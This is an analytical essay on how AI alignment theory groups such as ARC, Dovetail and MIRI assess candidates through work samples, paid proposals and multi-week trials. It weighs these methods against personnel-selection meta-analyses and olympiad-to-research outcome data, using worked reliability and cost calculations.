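Disagreement between markers can cancel out the benefit of a more realistic task. Suppose that with perfect marking, a puzzle test would have a validity of 0.3 and a proposal 0.45, but that two markers' scores correlate at 0.9 for the puzzle test and only 0.4 for the proposal. Multiplying each validity by the square root of the markers' correlation gives 0.28 for both. If two people mark each proposal independently and the employer averages their scores, the proposal's validity rises to 0.34, and with four markers it rises to 0.38. These inputs are guesses, but they suggest that a small team should have at least two people mark each proposal.

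ARC has more recently tried a contest with automatic scoring. In its White-Box Estimation Challenge, contestants write programs that estimate the average output of a random neural network. ARC ranks the programs by their error within a computing limit, a rule that a computer can apply identically to every entry. ARC can score entries this way only because it has already turned part of its research into a measurable target, so the score doesn't measure whether a contestant could have found that target. ARC also plans a separate prize for its favourite algorithmic idea, and choosing the winner will still require judgement.

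Open tasks also favour people who already know the agenda. During the ELK contest, one ARC employee guessed that a technically trained newcomer who was a good fit might need about 30 hours to produce a decent proposal, and that many alignment researchers could do it in under an hour. Holden Karnofsky, who sat on ARC's board, submitted proposals that would have earned $15,000 had he been eligible. He had almost no formal technical education but had spent a lot of time discussing AI safety, including with ARC's founder. His result suggests that the task was open to someone without a mathematics degree, but that access to the people who set it probably helped.

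Later entrants had to deal with any new counterexamples ARC had published during the contest, but they could also borrow earlier ideas. David Dalrymple, who won an early prize, estimated that he would have been half as likely to think of his proposal without an earlier comment by Scott Viteri, and suggested giving Viteri a quarter of the money.

Some of this advantage is relevant to the job, since someone who knows the agenda will be useful sooner. But it fades once a newcomer has caught up, which takes about six weeks at Dovetail, while an employer may keep a researcher for years. Dovetail's hour-long interview narrows the gap by giving every candidate some of the background before they write. Timed puzzles avoid most of the problem because they require no knowledge of alignment.

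For an employer with hundreds of applicants, a timed test is the practical first step. A paid proposal makes more sense for the last five or ten applicants, when two people have time to read each proposal carefully. Existing writing is worth reading when a candidate has some, but requiring it would exclude people who have never had a reason to write any. The ELK game is most useful before anyone applies, because someone who is bored after a weekend on it can learn that they would probably dislike the job without ARC having to interview them.

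## How does a paid trial of several weeks work?

An employer can find out whether a candidate can carry out a project only by letting them try. In its first hiring round, in December 2021, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) told applicants that it preferred to run a longer trial as well as the day-long work sample, though it accepted that this would not be practical for everyone.

### ARC's visiting researchers

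In 2023, the Alignment Research Center advertised visiting researcher positions lasting one to three months and expected to invite around half of the visitors to join full-time. It lowered that estimate to between one third and one half in a later posting.

The Alignment Research Center now offers these posts year-round. They typically last ten weeks, though the length can be flexible. Most of its team joined this way, and it sets "significantly higher requirements" for anyone applying directly for a permanent post.

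The invitation rates are forecasts, and ARC has not published how many visitors it invited. Even with a count, the long-run rate might be hard to estimate because the numbers are so small. ARC said in both postings that it had recently had between zero and three temporary staff at a time. If three of six visitors had received invitations, the long-run rate could plausibly be anything from 12 to 88 percent.

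During a visit, a supervisor sees how someone reacts when an approach fails, whether they ask for help too early or too late, and whether colleagues find them useful to talk to.

ARC's second way to try people out is to host MATS fellows. MATS lists possible interest in joining ARC full-time by September 2027 as essential for these fellows. Each fellow and their ARC mentor choose a project that suits ARC's goals and the fellow's preferences, such as designing an estimation algorithm or finding a counterexample to one that someone else has proposed. They meet for at least an hour a week, and two or three hours is not uncommon. ARC can use this much as it uses a visit, except that MATS does some of the selection first.

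### Ten weeks at Dovetail

In 2025, Dovetail advertised its ten-week fellowship as an "extended work-trial". It said that extending a fellowship would depend on how the collaboration went, including how well the fellow fitted into the group and how well their skills and interests suited the research. The pay was equivalent to £36,000 a year.

In its 2026 round, Dovetail raised the pay to £30 an hour, equivalent to £62,400 a year, and made any extension depend on funding. Fellows work remotely, full-time or as little as half-time. They finish with some kind of write-up, and Dovetail encourages them to give a talk. Candidates become fellows after two interviews and the paid proposal.

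Newcomers need about six weeks of the ten-week fellowship to get up to speed, which leaves a full-time fellow about four weeks of informed research before Dovetail has to decide. Big results take longer than the fellowship lasts, so the fellow will probably have no major result by then.

The start-up period may be longer still for people who work part-time. After its first paid cohort, Dovetail concluded that it took about three months to bring people up to speed. This may still agree with the earlier estimate, because Dovetail had paid its four fellows about $24,000 at $25 an hour, which is roughly 250 hours each, or about six weeks of full-time work. If start-up time depends on hours worked, a half-time fellow who works 200 hours in a ten-week trial will finish the trial before getting up to speed.

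That first cohort wrote four explanations of existing research and two posts with small original results, but no papers. Dovetail's leader still thought the fellowship had gone well enough to extend it by four months. He blamed the lack of papers mostly on the subject. Experimental projects can often produce a paper in three months, because researchers can train a small model and report what happened even if their hypothesis was wrong. He also thought his own lack of skill was part of the reason, and that he might have encouraged people to write explanations at the expense of new results.

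At least one member of the next cohort got further. About four and a half months after applications closed, Santiago Cifuentes gave the first of the talks Dovetail had scheduled for early 2026. He presented his extension of the theorem that capable agents must contain world models. Dovetail had suggested adapting that theorem as a possible project in its advertisement, so he had an exact statement and a proof to build on. Another fellow gave an introduction to computational mechanics, an existing theory. Comparing the two talks by how much new mathematics they contained would partly measure the choice of project.

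Any trial in alignment theory risks favouring work that produces results quickly. Someone who extends a known theorem can have a result within months, while someone looking for the right definition may have only a list of failed ones after the same time, even though their work may be more valuable. A supervisor can allow for this by assessing the quality of the failed attempts, but that takes close attention and a lot of judgement. The candidate also has a reason to choose a modest question they can probably answer, since it makes for a better final talk.

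### A programming trial at MIRI

Candidates rarely publish accounts of their trials. One who did was Arthur Milchior, a former postdoctoral researcher in logic and automata theory, who applied in 2019 for an internship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. He applied after seeing a post that encouraged software engineers to do so. The process had five parts:

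1. An online programming quiz, which he found extremely easy.
2. An hour-long call about his background and his reasons for applying.
3. A second hour-long call, with technical questions and a short programming exercise.
4. A paid programming project, with a limit of 14 hours over two days.
5. A four-day workshop in California on AI risk, which MIRI ran jointly with another organisation and which was only partly for recruitment.

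MIRI turned Milchior down half a week after the workshop. He was less surprised by the rejection than by having got so far. He had told MIRI early on that he had only skimmed its writing and was not convinced that the risk from AI was serious.

The MIRI recruiter who had handled Milchior's application replied publicly to his account. The recruiter wrote that Milchior had done well on the project, as expected. But even before the workshop, the recruiter's best guess was that Milchior knew too little about AI safety to be a good fit straight away. MIRI invited him anyway because it would have been very good if that guess had been wrong, but the workshop persuaded the recruiter that it was right.

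The project seems to have shown whether Milchior could program, as it was meant to. But the decision depended on whether he knew enough about AI safety, which the project couldn't show. MIRI could have asked him to read two papers and discuss them on a call, which would have cost both sides much less than a trip to California. Dovetail checks for interest in its subject earlier. Before it offered anyone a place in its first paid cohort, it rejected applicants who clearly weren't interested in agent foundations.

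The workshop was also an uncomfortable place to assess anyone. In some exercises, participants were asked to talk openly about their feelings or work on a personal problem. One of Milchior's main problems was that he needed a job, and the people teaching the exercises might help decide whether he got one. The recruiter agreed that this was awkward and didn't know how to fix it. A trial in which the candidate does the job avoids much of this, though the candidate still has to admit confusion to the person who will decide whether to hire them.

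Milchior's case is only a loose guide to trials for theorists, because the role was closer to engineering. MIRI has recruited mathematicians more gradually. They would typically study its research problems and attend a research workshop. They might then do paid research as contractors before either side considered a full-time job.

Short trials make more sense when a candidate can finish a typical piece of work in a day or two. METR, which began as ARC's evaluations team and measures what AI systems can do, usually makes its trial about two days long and in person, when it holds one. In other kinds of work, even a longer trial can have a short start-up period. MIRI advertised an eight-week fellowship in *Research Fellow, Technical Governance Team*, partly to find full-time staff. Fellows spend one week choosing a project and seven working on it.

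### How much ten weeks can reveal

The best argument for a long trial is that luck averages out. A theorist may spend three weeks finding out that a good idea fails, so a single week is a poor guide to ability. The strength of this argument depends on how quickly a longer trial gives a better estimate.

The reliability of a score is the correlation between two equivalent measurements of the same people. Suppose a supervisor scores every visitor's work in two different weeks, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.2. The average of several weeks will be more reliable, and the Spearman–Brown formula shows by how much. If one week has reliability r, the average of n weeks has reliability

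n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r).

With r = 0.2, ten weeks give 2 / 2.8, or 0.71. The 0.2 is an assumption, because no theory organisation has published weekly scores.

The formula comes from treating each week's score as a person's skill plus that week's luck. Let skill have a variance of 1 across visitors. If a single week has a reliability of 0.2, skill makes up one fifth of the total variance, so luck has a variance of 4. If luck is independent from week to week, averaging n weeks reduces its variance to 4/n. The reliability is then 1 / (1 + 4/n), which is 0.71 for ten weeks, as before.

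If the first six weeks at Dovetail are a start-up period that mostly shows how much a fellow already knew, only four weeks count, and the reliability falls to 0.5. Extending the trial by two weeks would give six useful weeks and raise the reliability to 0.6.

The early weeks of a trial are probably still informative, because they show how fast someone learns unfamiliar mathematics and whether they notice when they haven't understood something. A supervisor could learn more from these weeks by giving every newcomer the same paper to read and asking each to explain it in the third week.

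Low reliability reduces predictive validity by the same square-root rule that applies to disagreement between markers. If a trial would have a validity of 0.6 with no luck involved, its actual validity is 0.51 when all ten weeks count and 0.42 when only four do. An employer's chance of picking the better of two visitors then falls from 67 percent to 64 percent, a smaller loss than the drop in reliability might suggest.

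### One problem and one mentor

The calculation so far assumes that each week is an independent measurement, but in most trials it isn't. Suppose Ana and Ben are equally good visitors. Ana's problem yields to a technique she used in her doctorate, while Ben's contains an old unsolved question that nobody noticed when they chose it. Ana makes progress nearly every week and Ben makes almost none. All ten weeks of scores reflect the same luck in which problem each of them had.

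The mentor is another source of luck that lasts for the whole trial. One mentor may suggest the key step in the second week, while another is busy with a paper. Some mentors also judge more generously than others. In Dovetail's first paid cohort, each of the four fellows had a different project, and the leader found he couldn't keep up with the technical details of all of them at once. He thought this made him less useful to the fellows, and it must also have made their work harder to judge.

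We can add this to the model by splitting the luck in two. Of its variance of 4, let 1 come from the problem and the mentor and stay the same every week, while the other 3 comes from the week itself. Averaging shrinks only the second part, so the reliability is 1 / (1 + 1 + 3/n). A visitor who works on two problems, with a different mentor for each, also averages out half of the lasting luck:

| Weeks that count | Every week independent | One problem and one mentor | Two problems, each with its own mentor |
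|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| 46 (a year after a six-week start) | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

With one problem and one mentor, reliability can't rise above 0.5, however long the trial lasts. That figure depends on a guess about how much of the luck persists throughout the trial, but any persistent luck would limit reliability. Giving the visitor a second problem and a second mentor within a ten-week trial would raise reliability more than extending the trial to a year with only one of each.

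The employer can also easily miss the problem. In this model, scores from two different weeks of the same trial correlate at 0.4, because the lasting luck makes them alike. An employer who put 0.4 into the Spearman–Brown formula would conclude that ten weeks had a reliability of 0.87, twice the true figure. Ben's supervisor would see ten consistently poor weeks and be very sure of the verdict.

If only four weeks count, switching to a second problem is worthwhile in this model as long as learning it takes less than about a week and a half. Switching is more worthwhile when the second problem uses much of the same background. Most MATS fellows at ARC work on more than one project, and some have more than one mentor. They also work with other colleagues, so several people should have an opinion of each fellow. For those opinions to count as separate evidence, colleagues would have to write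 them down before discussing the fellow.

A visitor can find out in ten weeks whether they like the work and the people, but judging whether the research programme is likely to succeed may require far more knowledge than any trial can provide. That judgement matters a great deal to whether someone stays. David Matolcsi spent a little more than a year at ARC as a theoretical researcher, and his *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* describes the central difficulties he sees in ARC's research and why he became sceptical of it.

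### What a trial costs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) doesn't advertise a separate rate for visiting researchers. The nearest published figure is the $15,000 a month it paid interns in early 2022. At that rate, ten weeks would cost about $35,000. The rest of this estimate is calculated from published figures and a few assumptions, and ARC's real costs may be quite different.

If ARC invites half of its visitors and all of them accept, it pays for two trials per hire, or about $69,000. If it invites a third, it pays for three trials, or about $104,000. Both figures would rise if some visitors declined or if pay were higher. In 2023, ARC paid most people salaries of $150,000 to $400,000 a year, and ten weeks at the top of that range would cost about $77,000.

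Staff time adds to the cost. If each visitor takes five hours of colleagues' time a week for meetings and reading drafts, that time costs about $6,600 per trial at a salary in the middle of ARC's range, or between $13,000 and $20,000 per hire. The lost research matters more than the money. In a team of five full-time researchers, three visitors at once would take up about 7.5 percent of the team's working hours.

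At Dovetail's current rate, a full-time fellow costs £12,000 for ten weeks. Dovetail hasn't published the share of fellows it keeps on. If it kept half, each fellow it kept would cost £24,000 in trial pay, plus the £200 for each proposal, including those from candidates it didn't take.

These totals overstate how much a trial adds to the cost of hiring, because a visitor who stays would have drawn a salary for those ten weeks anyway. The added cost is the pay of visitors who leave, which at ARC would be about $35,000 per hire if half stay and $69,000 if a third do. An unsuitable permanent researcher who stayed for a year would cost at least $150,000 in salary. A trial can therefore save money by preventing a bad hire, but it may also deter strong candidates who can't leave a secure job or get a visa for a temporary one.

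A stricter standard costs more but should produce better hires. Suppose the trial has a validity of 0.4, which is roughly the model's estimate for ten weeks on one problem with one mentor. If ARC keeps the top half of its visitors, its hires will on average be about 0.32 standard deviations better than the average visitor. If it keeps the top third, the advantage rises to about 0.44. By the estimates above, the stricter standard adds $35,000 in trial pay per hire. That seems worthwhile for someone who may stay for years and help decide what the group works on, if ARC can find enough good visitors and has time to supervise them.

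### Research and training from the same weeks

Visitors who don't stay may still contribute to the research. On its blog, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) credits one piece of research to several of its researchers, visitors and collaborators, and names six of them. Some visits also lead to long careers at ARC. The person who wrote a 2025 blog post about ARC's recent progress first came as an intern in 2022.

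A fair estimate of the trial's cost would subtract the value of this research. That value is hard to estimate, because a permanent researcher might have been able to finish a newcomer's first project in two weeks. The supervisor's help may also have taken more time than the result was worth. Explanations of existing work, like those from Dovetail's first paid cohort, can save time for everyone who joins later.

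A visitor who leaves after ten weeks has learned a field that few universities teach and received regular feedback from people who work in it. MATS expects many of its theory fellows to keep refining their results after the fellowship ends. An employer that looks only at what visitors have finished by the tenth week will miss some of what the trial produced.

Not every employer wants to provide this training. Sequent, a new non-profit that brings together researchers from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute, hopes to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, but it doesn't currently plan to recruit early-career researchers who need substantial mentorship. Its founders admit that this could reduce opportunities for newcomers, partly because Sequent will compete with other groups for the experienced researchers who might have taught those newcomers. If other large employers do the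 same, they will depend on smaller groups such as ARC and Dovetail to train the people they later want to hire.

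## What does research on hiring and on mathematicians' careers say?

Neither the Alignment Research Center (ARC) nor Dovetail has published candidates' scores alongside the research those candidates later produced, and both have hired too few people for such a comparison to be informative. Even in a study of 50 people, a measured correlation of 0.3 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.53. Psychologists who study hiring address this problem with meta-analysis, which pools the results of many small studies, and they have covered most of the methods employers use.

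Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, used 85 years of research to estimate the predictive validity of 19 selection methods. Work samples had the highest estimate, 0.54. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, reexamined the evidence, added newer meta-analyses, and estimated lower validity for most methods.

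| Method | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues | Middle 80 percent of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 to 0.66 |
| Job knowledge tests | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.57 |
| Work samples | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 to 0.45 |
| Cognitive ability tests | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 to 0.49 |
| Unstructured interviews | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 to 0.39 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 to 0.21 |
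| Job tryouts | 0.44 | No new estimate | |
| Reference checks | 0.26 | No new estimate | |

The fall from 0.54 to 0.33 means, by the earlier formula, that a work sample picks the better of two random candidates 61 percent of the time instead of 68 percent.

In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers on a fixed scale. These interviews have the highest average validity, but it varies widely between settings. The validity of work samples is more consistent, so an employer who mainly wants to avoid a useless method might prefer them.

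### Why the figure for work samples fell

Schmidt and Hunter took the 0.54 from Hunter and Hunter (1984), *Validity and Utility of Alternative Predictors of Job Performance*, and Sackett and colleagues trace it back to a 1974 review. Roth, Bobko and McFarland (2005) examined that older evidence in *A meta-analysis of work sample test validity* and found serious faults in it. The 1974 review had counted some written tests of job knowledge as work samples. Some of its studies had also compared only the best third of workers with the worst third. Leaving out the middle third exaggerates a correlation, turning a true 0.26 into about 0.31.

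In other studies, the person rating a worker's performance already knew the worker's test score or had given the test. Roth and colleagues pooled six such results separately and got an average correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.26 across the studies without these faults. Knowing the scores probably influenced the ratings. An employer could easily make the same mistake with a paid trial by asking the mentor who recommended a visitor how well that visitor is doing a year later.

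The correlation rose from 0.26 to 0.33 after a correction for the unreliability of supervisors' ratings. Two supervisors' ratings of the same workers typically have a correlation of only about 0.6. Dividing 0.26 by √0.6 gives 0.34, an estimate of the correlation if performance were measured perfectly. This is the square-root rule for disagreement between markers, used in reverse. The published figure is slightly lower than 0.34 because some studies used objective measures of performance, which are more reliable.

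Of the 54 studies that Roth and colleagues found, 53 tested people who already had the job. Schmidt and Hunter also point out that employers can use work samples only with applicants who already know the work or have trained for it. Many applicants to ARC have neither the knowledge nor the training, so the 0.33 figure may not apply to them.

### How hiring only the best can hide a good test

The figure for work samples fell because of better data. The figures for cognitive ability and interviews fell mainly because of a dispute about range restriction, which is when a correlation shrinks because an employer hires and observes only people with high scores.

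Suppose scores on a test correlate at 0.5 with later performance among all applicants, and an employer hires the top tenth of scorers. Put scores and performance on scales where each has a variance of 1 across all applicants:

1. The test score accounts for 0.5² = 0.25 of the variance in performance. Everything else, such as persistence and luck, accounts for the other 0.75.
2. Among the top tenth, scores are much more alike. Their standard deviation is 0.41, so their variance is about 0.17.
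3. The part of performance that depends on the score shrinks in proportion, to 0.25 × 0.17, or about 0.042. The other part stays at 0.75.
4. The score now accounts for 0.042 out of 0.792, or 5.3 percent of the variance among the people hired. The square root of that is a correlation of 0.23.

An employer who looks only at the people it hired will think the test is less than half as good as it is. With very few hires, the test may even appear harmful. If an organisation hired five people from the top tenth on this test, there would be about a one in three chance that the higher scorers among them would turn out to be worse researchers on the whole.

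Psychologists can reverse the calculation and turn the 0.23 back into 0.5 if the employer chose people by their test scores. In about 80 percent of the studies in these meta-analyses, the employer had hired people on some other basis, and researchers tested them later as current employees. If that other basis correlates 0.5 with the test, even hiring only the top tenth reduces the standard deviation of test scores only to 0.89, and the correlation hardly needs correcting.

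Earlier meta-analysts had usually measured the shrinkage in the few studies where it was large, then applied the same correction to all of them. For interviews, they had measurements from only 14 of 245 studies. Applying the correction for hiring the top tenth of applicants to a sample with no range restriction would inflate a true correlation of 0.23 to 0.5.

Schmidt and Hunter's estimate of 0.51 for cognitive ability came from a US government programme that compared workers' test scores with their supervisors' ratings. The average correlation was 0.28, which rose to 0.36 after correcting for unreliable ratings and to 0.51 after also correcting for range restriction. But the employers had never seen the test scores, so the range restriction correction would be right only if they had been extremely selective and had chosen people by something that correlated with the test at 0.8 or more.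 Sackett and colleagues dropped that correction, combined the result with other data, and got 0.31.

Selective admissions can also restrict range less than they seem to. Sackett and colleagues cite data from 174 colleges and universities that on average offered places to 62 percent of applicants. If these colleges had selected only on the SAT, a standard US admission test, the standard deviation of scores would have been 1.54 times as large among applicants as among enrolled students. The actual ratio averaged 1.2, because colleges also use many other criteria and some applicants turn down their offers.

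### The critics and the newer data

Oh, Le and Roth have criticised the revision, arguing that range restriction can have a real effect on studies of current employees too. Suppose an employer hired the top tenth of applicants on an older version of the same test, or on another test that correlates with it at 0.8. The standard deviation of scores among those employees would be 0.68 times that among applicants, and the uncorrected correlation would make the test look worse than it is.

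Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, agree that this can happen, but only when the correlation is above 0.7 and the employer hires a tenth of applicants or fewer. They argue that such cases cannot be typical of the studies in the meta-analyses. Their own figures may still be a little low, because they chose to make no correction rather than guess at one. When they added a modest correction throughout in their 2022 paper, the figures rose to 0.36 for work samples, 0.34 for cognitive ability and 0.45 for structured interviews, which is not enough to restore the old ranking.

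The critics' case is stronger for a small research organisation than for an average employer. ARC hires a small fraction of its applicants, and its puzzles, onsite day and trial may all test much of the same ability. If ARC checked its take-home test on its own staff, it would probably face the conditions that Oh, Le and Roth describe.

Newer data have lowered the estimate for cognitive ability further. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) pools only studies from this century, covering 153 samples and 40,740 people. The average correlation was 0.16 before correction and 0.22 after. Sackett and colleagues discuss a very similar result, 0.23 from 113 studies. They pass on the possible explanation that fewer of the newer studies are of manufacturing and that employers now count teamwork and helpfulness as part of good performance. If that is right,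 the figure has fallen partly because the meaning of "performance" has changed. Puzzle-solving ability could still matter a lot in a job that consists mostly of solving hard problems.

Some older evidence suggests that cognitive ability matters more in demanding jobs. Schmidt and Hunter report validities of 0.23 for unskilled work, 0.51 for jobs of medium complexity and 0.58 for professional and managerial work. These figures come from the government programme with the disputed correction. Removing the same correction from each would lower them to about 0.16, 0.37 and 0.43, but validity would still rise with job complexity.

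### Which figure fits a proof test?

A three-hour test of mathematics puzzles doesn't fall neatly into any of these categories. Roth and colleagues counted a test as a work sample only if candidates did tasks very similar to those in the job, under standard conditions, with scoring that experts in the occupation had helped design. Puzzles that need only school mathematics are arguably closer to a cognitive ability test, which would suggest a validity between 0.2 and 0.35. If the questions draw on probability or computational complexity, the test partly measures job knowledge, and the estimated validity of job knowledge tests is 0.40.

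That estimate covers only knowledge tests written for the job. The average uncorrected correlation was 0.31 in the 59 studies of such tests, but 0.22 across all 164 studies, which included tests with no real connection to the job. An employer in alignment theory should therefore base its questions on the mathematics its researchers use, though this puts people from other fields at a disadvantage.

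ARC's onsite day seems more like a true work sample, as long as the tasks are similar and scored the same way for every candidate. Dovetail's paid proposal is harder to classify. Roth and colleagues excluded tests in which people only say what they would do, and a research proposal is partly that. But planning a project is also part of a researcher's job, and a proposal that already contains a small result shows some of the candidate's actual work. Dovetail's second interview is hard to standardise because it takes a different course with each candidate. It somewhat resembles the unstructured interviews that average 0.19, although it is also a sample of how the person discusses research.

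Combining a work sample with a cognitive ability test helps less than it once appeared to. Schmidt and Hunter calculated that the two together would have a validity of 0.63. The same formula gives 0.39 with the revised figures and the correlation of 0.32 that Roth and colleagues found between the two types of test. With the newer figure of 0.22 for cognitive ability, it gives 0.35, which is hardly better than the work sample alone.

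Estimates for larger combinations of methods have fallen less. Sackett and colleagues estimate that six common methods together, including a structured interview, would have a validity of 0.61, against 0.66 by the old figures. Leaving out cognitive ability reduces the 0.61 only to 0.56. This suggests that ARC could drop its puzzles and still select almost as well if its other stages were good, but the calculation is for ordinary jobs. Newcomers to alignment theory spend weeks learning before they can contribute, and cognitive ability has long been a very strong predictor of how well people learn in training and education, although nobody has yet rechecked those figures for the same error.

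### Ratings by a supervisor

Most of these studies measure "performance" by a supervisor's rating. Ratings are a reasonable measure for electricians, because a supervisor can see within a few weeks whether the wiring works. A theorist's supervisor may have to wait years to learn whether a definition was useful. Until then, the rating will depend heavily on whether the theorist seems clever, writes clearly and is pleasant to work with. A test could predict those things well and still be little help in predicting who will find an important result.

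Sackett and colleagues complain that many studies describe supervisors' ratings only as an overall score, so readers can't tell whether the ratings cover just the quality of the work or also helpfulness and good conduct. An employer in alignment theory would want to give much more weight to the work itself.

Psychologists also distinguish between maximum performance, which is what people can do when they try their hardest for a short time, and typical performance, which is what they do over months. In a large US military project in the 1980s, soldiers carried out tasks such as mending a broken radio while a trained observer ticked off each step, and most of them presumably did their best. A timed proof test likewise measures maximum performance, but research depends more on typical performance, since a theorist can spend months on the wrong thing without anyone noticing. A ten-week trial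 comes closer to measuring typical performance, though a visitor who hopes for a permanent post will probably work harder than usual.

Few people in the studies do anything like this work. Roth and colleagues sorted jobs into five levels of complexity, with scientists in the highest, and found no clear trend in validity across the levels. This gives mild support for applying the 0.33 to researchers, but they had few studies at each level.

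Ratings also understate how much more some people achieve than others. Schmidt and Hunter estimate the practical gain from a selection method by multiplying its validity by the standard deviation of output among workers and by how many standard deviations the hired person's score is above average. In professional and managerial jobs, the standard deviation of output is about 48 percent of the average. The top scorer out of ten typically scores 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With a validity of 0.33, the employer can expect this person to produce about 24 percent more than someone chosen at random (0.33 × 48 × 1.54). With the old validity of 0.54, the gain would be 40 percent.

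Output probably varies far more than this in research, so a weak test could be worth more to ARC than a stronger one would be to an ordinary employer.

### Job tryouts

The job tryout, in which someone does the actual work for a period before the employer decides whether to keep them, is the closest thing to a paid trial in this literature. Schmidt and Hunter's estimate of 0.44 for tryouts comes from Hunter and Hunter's 1984 paper.

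Hunter and Hunter were mainly interested in alternatives to ability tests for entry-level jobs in the US federal government. They estimated that switching to job tryouts would cost $3.12 billion a year, the smallest loss among the substitutes they considered. They assumed that ability tests had a validity of 0.53. If the true figure is 0.31 or 0.22, a tryout is the better predictor, provided its estimated validity of 0.44 is right.

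The job tryout figure was never corrected for range restriction, so the main criticism of the old figures doesn't apply to it. But there is still reason to doubt it, because the same paper's figure of 0.54 for work samples was also uncorrected and fell by more than a third when Roth and colleagues looked at better studies. Nobody has done a similar review for job tryouts, and Sackett and colleagues listed them among the methods with too little information for a new estimate.

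Even if a validity of 0.44 is correct for entry-level jobs, a trial at ARC could predict performance better or worse than that. Schmidt and Hunter thought range restriction was unlikely in tryouts, but ARC chooses its visitors carefully, so they will vary less than a random group of applicants would. If this screening reduced the standard deviation of trial performance by a tenth, the validity would fall from 0.44 to 0.40, about the same as the earlier estimate for a ten-week trial on one problem with one mentor. The agreement is not strong evidence for either figure, because the earlier estimate came from a model with guessed inputs.

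ARC's trial resembles the job more than a test does, but theoretical work is slow. In ten weeks, a new clerk can finish hundreds of pieces of work, enough to show a clear error rate, while a theorist may finish one.

### Olympiad scores and later mathematics

Publications and citations measure mathematical research in a way that doesn't depend on a supervisor. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) used them to follow all 4,710 people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. Each country sends up to six competitors, who attempt six problems worth seven points each. The average score in this period was 16 out of 42.

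Agarwal and Gaule looked up each competitor in databases of mathematical doctorates and publications up to 2015. This gave everyone at least 15 years to produce something. After allowing for differences between countries and between contest years, they found that each extra point went with:

- a 1 percentage point higher chance of a doctorate in mathematics, which 22 percent of competitors obtained;
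- 2.6 percent more publications;
- 4.3 percent more citations;
- a 0.1 percentage point higher chance of speaking at the International Congress of Mathematicians, an honour that about 1 percent received.

The standard deviation of scores was 11.3 points, so someone who scored one standard deviation higher was about 11 percentage points more likely to get a doctorate. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, similar to the hiring studies' figures for ability tests in ordinary jobs.

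The correlation with speaking at the Congress is only about 0.14, but by the same estimates, a competitor who scored one standard deviation above the average had about two and a half times the average chance of speaking there. When an outcome is very rare, a test can have a low correlation with it even though high scorers are much more likely than average to achieve it. That is encouraging for an employer who hopes to find one exceptional theorist and can accept that most high scorers won't be exceptional.

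Some of the link between scores and publications arises because high scorers are more likely to become mathematicians. We can estimate how much from the published averages if we assume that only people with a mathematics doctorate publish mathematics, and that the additional people who earn doctorates at higher scores publish as much as other doctorate holders. The increase in doctorates would then account for about three quarters of the increase in publications. The remaining quarter would mean that, among people with a doctorate, each extra point goes with roughly 3 percent more publications. This rough figure is more relevant to ARC than the overall increase, because ARC can already see from an application whether someone has a doctorate.

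In a separate analysis, Agarwal and Gaule found that each point on either of the two hardest problems was associated with a 1.3 percentage point higher chance of a doctorate, compared with 0.9 for a point on one of the other four. The associated increases in publications and citations were also about 1.8 times as large for the hardest problems as for the others. ARC's 2023 test was generally easier than an olympiad. If this pattern holds for adults, ARC would learn more about its strongest applicants by adding a question or two that few of them can finish.

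High scores might also lead to success simply because they impress universities. To check this, Agarwal and Gaule compared people who just reached the score for a medal, or for a better medal, with people who just missed it. The two groups have nearly the same ability, but only one can put the medal on a CV. Those who just reached the score were 1.4 percentage points more likely to get a doctorate, with a margin of error of about 5 points. The medal itself seems to make little difference, though the study could have missed a modest effect.

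All these results are harder to apply to other people because countries choose their teams through contests that closely resemble the olympiad, so nearly every competitor is already exceptional at this kind of problem. The correlation between such scores and later research could well be higher among a wider group of mathematics students, because the students' abilities would vary more. Countries also differ in how many students compete for the six places on the team, so a competitor from one country might not have made the team in another.

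The data also don't show how many good mathematicians would have scored badly. Agarwal and Gaule report that an olympiad gold medallist is fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize for mathematicians under 40, as someone with a doctorate from a top-ten mathematics department. But fewer than a dozen of the 4,710 competitors won one, so the exact ratio is uncertain. Only 665 medallists from these contests completed mathematics doctorates, compared with about 89,000 people in total who did so between 1990 and 2010. An employer who recruited only olympiad medallists would exclude more than 99 percent of trained mathematicians. Agarwal and Gaule stress that some people do excellent research without ever doing well at contests or enjoying them.

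The study confirms that research output is extremely uneven. The competitors received more than 160,000 citations in total, and one person received about 11,000 of them. Because a few such people can dominate an average, Agarwal and Gaule analysed publications and citations on a logarithmic scale.

Among competitors with equal scores, those from low-income countries also produced 34 percent fewer publications than those from high-income countries. By the same estimates, scoring 12 points lower goes with a gap of about that size. Agarwal and Gaule could not establish the cause, but weaker universities and a need to earn money sooner are plausible explanations. If they are right, part of what any test fails to predict depends on where and with whom a person works, which an employer can partly control.

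## Have such tests predicted research performance in AI safety?

The olympiad study followed thousands of people for at least 15 years. No alignment theory organisation appears to have published even a small comparison of this kind, and a team of a few people would struggle to make a useful one.

### How many hires it would take

Suppose a test's scores correlate at 0.3 with research output. A team wants an 80 percent chance of detecting this, using the usual standard, under which a worthless test looks related to output only one time in 20. The number of hires it needs follows from a standard approximation:

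1. Convert the correlation r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which is 0.31 when r is 0.3. In samples of n people, the measured z varies around the true one with a standard deviation of about 1/√(n − 3).
2. To meet the standard, the measured z must be at least 1.96 standard deviations from zero. To get there 80 percent of the time, the true z must be 0.84 standard deviations further out, or 2.80 in all.
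3. So 0.31 × √(n − 3) must equal 2.80, which gives n of about 85.

The Alignment Research Center had four permanent staff when it last advertised its take-home test. With four people, a correlation between test scores and research performance would have to be above 0.95 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

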